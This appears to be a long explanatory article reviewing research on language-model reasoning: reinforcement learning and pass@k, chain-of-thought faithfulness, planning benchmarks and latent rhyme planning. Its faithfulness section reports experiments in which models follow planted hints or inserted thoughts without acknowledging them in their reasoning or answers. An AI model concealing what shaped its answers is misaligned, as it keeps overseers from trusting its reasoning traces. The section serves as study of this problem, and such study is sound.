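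Two further versions of Llama learned from examples with an empty chain of thought or one filled with placeholder tokens. Both reached roughly 30–35%, about the same as Llama without priming. Longer output therefore did not help by itself, just as a row of dots had not helped the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022.

Most surprisingly, Llama learned as much from examples that showed the habits but always ended in a wrong solution as it did from correct ones. The wrong examples still showed how to try a combination, compare the result with the target and try another, so Llama could learn more from them than the surface of reasoning. After Llama had picked up the habits by imitation, reinforcement learning rewarded it only for reaching the target, so the habits lasted only if they helped it do that.

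Qwen's later training also suggests that the wording did not matter. At first it wrote humanlike comments on its failed attempts, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped these comments but still tried one combination after another until it found one that worked.

These were small models playing one game, and the priming examples came from the same game. To reduce this overlap, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with written-out thinking, and trained Llama on the result. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. Pages that showed few of the habits, rewritten in the same way, helped little. So Llama didn't need to see Countdown solutions first to match Qwen, although the models were still tested on Countdown.

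Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of false starts in the examples given to a model before reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights reached 38.9% on Countdown after examples with no false starts, 69.7% with one, and 32.4% with three. On an easier puzzle about transforming a row of cells, it did best with none. On sudoku it scored 14.4% with none and 28.9% with five, but solved nothing with one or ten, so the training was evidently unstable. The Countdown result is hard to explain if backtracking is only a mannerism, because then no particular amount of it should work best.

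Changing a model's reasoning style can also affect its accuracy without any further training. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that smaller Qwen3 models often repeated their reasoning without making progress, while the largest was better at checking whether a method suited the problem. Steering the smaller models towards the largest one's style raised their accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 3.3–5.7%.

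### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The 2026 proofs left open whether reasoning models owe their ability to imitating text or to later rewards. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts. One way to investigate is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, the rewards have made an existing ability more reliable rather than creating a new one.

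The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers collect n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right. For a single attempt, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

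*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

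A base model might get some answers right by luck if it has hundreds of tries. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of the problems, it had produced at least one valid chain of thought. They also found that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

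Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve in this comparison. Distillation is a form of imitation in which a model is trained on reasoning written by a stronger one. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. But R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where R1's ability came from.

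Several later results agree with Yue and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in two smaller Qwen models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from a study of models' internal activity that the training changed which answers the models gave, but not how they represented arithmetic errors.

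### Problems the base model could not solve

Other experiments found gains that more attempts by the base model could not match. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) confirms that, given enough attempts, a base model with 7 billion weights overtook its trained version on competition mathematics, but at 32 billion weights the trained version stayed ahead throughout. At both sizes, training extended what the models could solve on a type of logic puzzle that probably appears less often in training text. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the models could look things up with tools, and the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. Most of its improvement came from making better use of the information it found.

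Because it is hard to know what a commercial base model has already been trained on, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules allow certain strings to be replaced with single letters, such as dff with b, ae with c, and bc with a, so the model can shorten dffae to bae, then to bc, then to a. They first trained the model only on single steps like these. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for ending on the right letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

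The model first became better at the individual steps. Later it began to combine them, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" in one move, although nobody had shown it such shortcuts. On the two hardest of five levels, the original model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. A lucky attempt can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and a model that imitates the whole attempt learns that step too. Their reinforcement learning method compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures, which imitating successes alone could not do.

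The token limit makes the result less dramatic than it sounds, because the original model might have solved some of the hard problems by the slow route if it had been allowed to write more. Training gave it a shorter method, which it had lacked. The researchers found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, simplified logical circuits. After training, it found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

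*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers one explanation for the conflicting results. In its experiments, reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only if the model had already learned the component skills well enough. Otherwise, reinforcement learning only made solutions the model could already produce more likely.

The way labs usually run the training offers another explanation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training programs often make only eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably near 1/8. At that rate, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model may stop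 finding rare solutions to other problems. In one run, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the total fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that training is most likely to damage performance on problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight training attempts will fail about 92% of the time, so training seldom has a success to reinforce.

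The finding that base models win at large k is therefore good evidence that much of the ability on familiar mathematics was there before the rewards, but not that rewards can never add any. It is also not obvious that a base model "has" an ability that it shows once in a thousand attempts. Someone would have to pick out the one correct answer, and a model that gets it right every time is more capable in any practical sense. These experiments all used fairly small open models, and developers may train the leading systems for much longer and on more varied tasks. Longer training helped even in the study of the 29 problems, where accuracy seemed to level off but then rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 more steps.

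### Two claims about the text

A chain of thought can help a model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. These two claims need different tests, though people often treat them as one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that reading the steps isn't enough to tell whether the description is accurate, because even if they are correct and lead to the answer, the model may have found the answer some other way and written the steps to fit.

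A better test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. In the cafeteria problem, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9. If an experimenter changes the result of the first step from 3 to 4, a model that relies on that written step should answer 10, while one that ignores it should still answer 9.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Experimenters can also stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, the answer often stayed the same, especially in larger models.

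Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the test before any reasoning and then after each sentence of it. They mainly used Qwen3 models, along with an open OpenAI model at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the share of questions on which the model never changed the answer it gave with no reasoning.

| Task | Answer never changed |
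|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

Their title describes the first three tasks better than it describes mathematics, where the models changed their answer during the reasoning on most problems. Some changes lasted only a sentence or two, but even when the researchers ignored these, the share of problems without a change rose only to 13–38%. A model choosing between a few tools can usually pick the right one immediately, but it can solve few mathematics problems that quickly.

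Even in mathematics, the models typically wrote between a quarter and a half of their reasoning after they had stopped changing their answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) similarly reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. Much of this text repeated or rechecked earlier work. Rechecking can be useful even when the answer stays the same, because it gives more reason to trust the answer. But much of the text was unnecessary in practice. When Datta and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to decide when to stop, they could save about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lose less than 2% in accuracy.

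### Inserting errors

If a model uses its written steps, an error in them should lead to a wrong answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a flaw in the usual test of this. Standard solutions to school mathematics problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia put errors into the last third of these solutions, including that line, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest of the solution, similar errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer.

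Garcia then gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with about 7 billion weights got almost nothing right, while one with 14 billion followed the wrong line 30% of the time and one with 32 billion about 1% of the time. In these tests the models were reading a finished solution, not writing their own. When Garcia examined models as they wrote, fewer than 5% of the answers were settled early on. So a small model may work through a problem properly and still follow the last line when it reads someone else's solution.

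In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested steps that the models had written themselves. The questions used made-up facts about invented names, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. For example, if Dax's guide is Grunkum and Grunkum's guide is Velp, then the guide of Dax's guide is Velp. Each question took two to six steps, and the models had to write down the name they reached at each step.

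In one test, the researchers replaced a name in Qwen3-4B's text with another and let the model continue. It gave the answer that followed from the new name 88.2% of the time. In a second test, they used activation patching to copy in the model's internal activity from a version of the problem in which the step led to a different name. The final answer changed to the predicted one 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they copied the same activity to a random position. Even patching the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the fact itself.

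This is strong evidence that the model was using what it had written. When the researchers interfered with a step, the answer changed to the particular name that the altered step implied, whereas general damage might only have made the answer worse. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its success rate in the patching test fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. Its text may have become less connected to its answers as the problems got harder. But both models were small, and looking up names is a much simpler task than writing a proof.

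Kambhampati and colleagues warn against taking such text at face value. Their warning seems too strong for Qwen3-4B on this task, since a written name usually affected the answer as it should.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Even if every written step affects the answer, the text may omit something else that affected it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, B. Another said that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to B after seeing the hint, Young counted the answer as influenced, and an AI judge decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged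 the hint's influence.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The kind of hint mattered more than model size. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

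These percentages depend heavily on the method. A similar, earlier study from 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. For the professor hint, a second method that began by searching for telltale phrases gave a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Models evidently often mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had determined their answer.

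A model may also mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer to the user. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers are often short, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the model was hiding anything. Cases in which neither mentions the hint are more telling, and Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that they make up 11.8% of cases in which a model followed the hint.

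The hint experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out part of what led to an answer, but the steps it does contain may still have affected that answer. A model might initially favour B because of the professor, try to construct an argument for B, and give a different answer if the argument failed. People can reason this way too, and their arguments can still influence their conclusions.

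*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on both claims. The researchers inserted a thought into the models' reasoning with an instruction to leave out something they would normally mention, such as Albert Einstein. Some of the inserted thoughts gave a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others expressed hatred of humans. The inserted text changed what the models wrote, but the models didn't report its influence.

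## Can models make valid plans?

A chain of thought can leave out part of how a model reached its answer. This matters less for a plan, because a program can carry it out step by step and check whether it works. Planning problems have therefore become one of the main tests of whether models reason.

### States, actions and goals

A formal planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when the action happens and the goal is true at the end.

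The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | The block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty | The hand holds the block |
| Put down a block | The hand holds the block | The block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty |
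| Unstack a block from another | The block is clear and on the other block, and the hand is empty | The hand holds the block, and the other block is clear |
| Stack a block on another | The hand holds the block, and the other block is clear | The block is clear and on the other block, which is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |

Suppose that C is on A, while A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. It is tempting to put A on B first, since that achieves half of the goal. But B then has A on top of it and can't move onto C until A comes off again. The shortest plan takes six actions:

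1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail immediately, because C is on top of A. Validation programs such as VAL find errors like this automatically, so nobody has to judge whether a plan sounds sensible.

Experimenters can also make the problems as hard as they like by adding blocks. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, five blocks in 501 and ten in nearly 59 million. A program can generate new problems at random, so a model can't have memorised their solutions, though it may have learned a general method from its training text.

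### Failure with disguised names

Kambhampati's group built a collection of such tests, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) describe in *PlanBench*. The collection includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. An early version of a follow-up study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), found that only about 3% of the plans that models of the time wrote were valid. In the later version, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) added GPT-4, which solved 210 of the 600 problems without seeing a worked example. They also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 found a valid plan.

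The same study includes the test with disguised names that Kambhampati uses as evidence for approximate retrieval. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. The researchers concluded that its successes on the ordinary version probably came from pattern matching.

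Another of their experiments supports this. They gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that can repair a flawed draft. On ordinary Blocksworld problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from nothing. On the disguised problems it needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's draft, so the draft did not help.

The researchers tested people only on the ordinary version, so people might also find the disguised one harder. But difficulty with strange words can't easily explain why GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when the group later gave it a key for translating the disguised names back into the ordinary ones.

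### Maps that the model has to piece together

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion using a different kind of problem. They adapted psychological experiments in which people learn the layout of an environment and then plan a route through it. The prompt describes the connections between places, and the model has to work out the map from them.

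In one prompt, room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with $50 in room 6. The prompt then changes the connections so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. The model should now start with room 1 to get the $50, although the prompt never describes that whole route.

GPT-4 did best of the eight models, but its average score fell from 0.99 out of 1 on one-step paths to 0.55 on three-step paths. On a map with dense clusters of rooms, the researchers asked it to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away. It failed in all 30 attempts when they minimised the randomness in its answers, and succeeded at most 10% of the time when they allowed more. It could correctly list which rooms were connected, but its routes used connections that didn't exist, went round in loops or were longer than necessary.

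Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no "out-of-the-box planning ability", though their results depended on the prompt. GPT-4's score on one kind of shortcut problem rose from 0.56 to 1.00 with a chain-of-thought prompt, but such a prompt did not improve its score on another kind.

### The first reasoning models

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, on the same 600 Blocksworld problems within a week of its release. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that it solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, on which no earlier model had reached 5% with a standard prompt, and 37.3% of a new version that used random strings.

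They had previously called language models approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained to be "an approximate reasoner". But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

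### New problems for newer models

Five blocks are too few to test current models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (November 2025, since revised). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks required plans of more than 1,000 steps.

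Each prompt gave the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three leading planning programs with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The best of these was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks.

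The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. The disguised versions replace every name with a random string, which makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
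| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to marked places) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

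GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with disguised ones, much like the models Kambhampati's group tested in 2023. Newer models' scores fell less when the names were disguised. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. If capability means success that survives a change of content, Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly has a planning capability that GPT-4 lacked.

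The plans were also long. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, which it would probably not have managed if it made even one mistake in every thousand steps.

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less secure. It comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Chance also affects the results when a model has only one attempt at each task. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks when random strings replaced the meaningful names, which is hard to explain except by chance. The result is stronger evidence that the best model is now roughly as good as a specialised planner than that it is better.

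### Did the model recognise the disguised problems?

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it could identify some domains despite their disguised names. Given a grid in which something pushes other things, for example, it would work out that the problem was Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success with disguised names depended on recalling what it had read about a domain, it should have done much worse on the four it didn't recognise.

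Recognising a domain gave Gemini no visible advantage. In the four domains it did not recognise, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with disguised ones, losing four tasks in Childsnack and one in each of the others. In the four it recognised, its total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97.

Gemini may have recognised Spanner, for example, without mentioning it, and this check would miss that. But recognition alone couldn't supply a plan for a newly generated task. At most, it could help the model recall a method, which it would still have to apply correctly to hundreds of meaningless strings.

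Meaningful names made the tasks easier. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It might have solved some of the disguised tasks it failed if the limit had been higher.

### Cost, validity and length

The planning programs ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time, so it makes little sense to use a model when a planning program can solve the task. Models are more useful when someone has described a problem in ordinary language but nobody has written it out formally.

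A model's plan is also not guaranteed to be valid. A conventional planner that runs out of time returns nothing, whereas a model can return a plan that looks complete but fails halfway. Anyone who relies on a model's plans needs a separate program to check them.

The study accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal, which always works but can waste many moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan. It used restricted Blocksworld problems for which a simple formula gives the minimum number of actions. Moving each block that is in the way to the table takes two actions, and stacking each block in the goal tower above the lowest takes two more.

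Gemini found the shortest plan for some problems with over 100 goal blocks. It could also do this when the researchers rewrote the blocks as points in an abstract network, though it began to fail at smaller problem sizes. In the test that increased the number of goal blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%, although the researchers describe its precision as near-perfect. The share solved with the shortest plan fell to 10% when each starting tower contained two goal blocks, so that Gemini could no longer deal with each one separately. The researchers also report that conventional planners failed on many of these problems, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds.

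### How the models arrive at a plan

On the problems it solved, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 more reasoning tokens for each additional step in the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model worked through the blocks one at a time. Summaries of its reasoning support this interpretation because they list the blocks above each goal block in order. The token count is weaker evidence, because a model that drafts its plan before answering will write more for a longer plan regardless of how it found the steps.

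*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined models' reasoning as they played four-in-a-row. The models looked fewer moves ahead than people did. After the researchers controlled for how many alternatives each model considered, looking further ahead didn't explain which models played better. Human experts, however, play well mainly because they search deeper. Models may therefore plan successfully by a process quite different from a person's.

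### Uneven results on other planning tests

Results still vary widely between recent models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues updated *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) with models from 2026. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. When GPT-5.4 translated the problems into PDDL and passed them to a conventional planner, it solved all of them. These figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues because another language model judged the plans. When the researchers repeated the judging of GPT-5.4's answers, the scores on these planning tests varied by up to 10 points, far too little to explain the gap between the two models.

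Success on formal problems also doesn't carry over to every kind of planning. On the easy level of *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9% of the planning tasks and people solved 99.9%. The model averaged 49.8% on the full set.

### Two planning abilities

Some of this unevenness may arise because planning draws on more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,040 questions of eight kinds (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, July 2026). The questions covered parts of the task, such as what an action would change or whether a plan would work, and none required a whole plan.

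The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities from the pattern of their right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is the ability of whoever answers, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. They compared this with versions that had two or more abilities. In some versions, strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another. In others, a right answer required both:

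chance of a right answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model's first ability is 2 above the level a question requires, and its second is 2 below. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10.5%. Raising the first ability by another 2 increases this only to 11.7%. If the abilities could make up for each other, the same improvement would raise the chance from 50% to 88%.

The version that requires two abilities together gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers which actions are possible now, what state an action leads to and whether a given plan works. In the three-block example, this ability is enough to tell that A can't move while C is on top of it.

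They call the second one "structural enumeration". It covers questions about everything that could happen from a given state, such as whether any series of actions could reach a certain arrangement, or what must become true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block example, every successful plan must make A clear at some point.

Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning did much better at operational reasoning, but about the same at structural enumeration. The hardest questions were about which actions could ever become possible. Models that wrote out their reasoning got only 2.8% of these right when they had to produce the answer themselves, but 63% on true-or-false versions, where guessing would get about 50%. A test that supplies possible answers can therefore make this ability look much better than it is.

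A further experiment suggests that Qwen3.5-27B could make some use of a list of reachable states but often couldn't produce one. It answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable states correctly with ordinary reasoning, and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its programs represented the problem wrongly or missed possibilities.

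The study tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at identifying impossible goals. But o1-preview showed a similar imbalance in 2024, when it solved nearly all the small Blocksworld problems but usually failed to identify impossible goals. A model can solve a problem by finding one series of actions that works, whereas showing that a goal is impossible requires ruling out every series.

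A single verdict on whether models can plan is therefore misleading. A company that needs a delivery schedule can ask a model for one and check it with a program, and the results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest that this will often work. A security engineer, however, may need to know that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. A model's success at finding plans is little evidence that it can tell when no plan exists.

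## Do models plan ahead inside the network?

When a model writes out a plan for stacking blocks, a program can check every step. A model might also plan without writing anything down. Suppose it has to follow "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with a second line that rhymes. It could write whatever comes naturally and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose "night" before it starts and pick the earlier words to lead to it. Either way it might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night", so researchers can't tell from the poem which it did.

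A model that produces one token at a time could still plan ahead. For every token it reads, the network computes thousands of numbers at each layer, which make up its internal state at that position. This state helps it choose the next token, but attention heads can also carry information from it to every later position. The state at a line break could therefore contain information about a word that the model will write eight tokens later. Researchers call this latent planning.

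### How to look for a hidden plan

The simplest tool is a probe. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes on couplets like this one in three steps:

1. Give the model 1,000 first lines, let it finish each couplet, and record its internal state at the line break and the last word it went on to write.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict that last word from the state.
3. Test the classifier on 200 couplets that it has not seen.

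If the classifier does well, the state at the line break contains information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, but these predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The couplet probes did far better over a similar distance, so the models evidently don't store this kind of information for all text.

A probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects, however. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although counting in twos requires no plan. In a couplet, the state at the line break may encode the sound of "fright" because the word is nearby. At the end of the second line, the model could still get the sound from "fright" itself, without using that copy.

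To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change it and see what happens. Activation patching, which Studdiford and Lupyan used on everyday reasoning, works like this for couplets:

1. Run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear" and save its state at one position, such as the line break.
2. Run it on the "fright" version, but replace the state at that position with the saved one.
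3. Let the model finish the couplet, and check whether it rhymes with "fear" or "fright".

In one run, Ma and Rui patched the model's state at the last word of the first line and supplied "and hoped that" as the start of the second. The model continued with "someone would appear", although its prompt still contained "fright". When they patched in zeros or the state from a sentence about the weather instead, the model rarely if ever switched to the new rhyme, so the effect came from the content they copied in and not from disturbing the state.

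### Rabbit, habit and green

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model plans its rhymes. The researchers had set out to show that it didn't, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

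They trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", each of which ideally responds to a single concept. They then gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. The injection had an effect only at the line break. The planned word also shaped the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that lead to comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this wording to suit "habit".

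In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" injected, one of its lines ended in "hare", so the features may represent the animal as much as the word.

Suppressing "rabbit" is the more informative test because it shows that the model was relying on a goal of its own. Injecting "green" shows only that the model will write towards a goal that someone else has put there. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the planned words in the other poems or the model sometimes improvised. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of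 the prompts they have tried. The study is therefore good evidence that this model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't establish how often the model does so.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because neither the model's weights nor the second network is public. Other researchers have therefore looked for the same effect in open models.

### Planning forwards and backwards

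Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning as requiring both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that suit it. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may change the answer. But the model could have predicted "is" without knowing the capital, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

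A better test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper", so it needs some idea of the noun to choose the right article.

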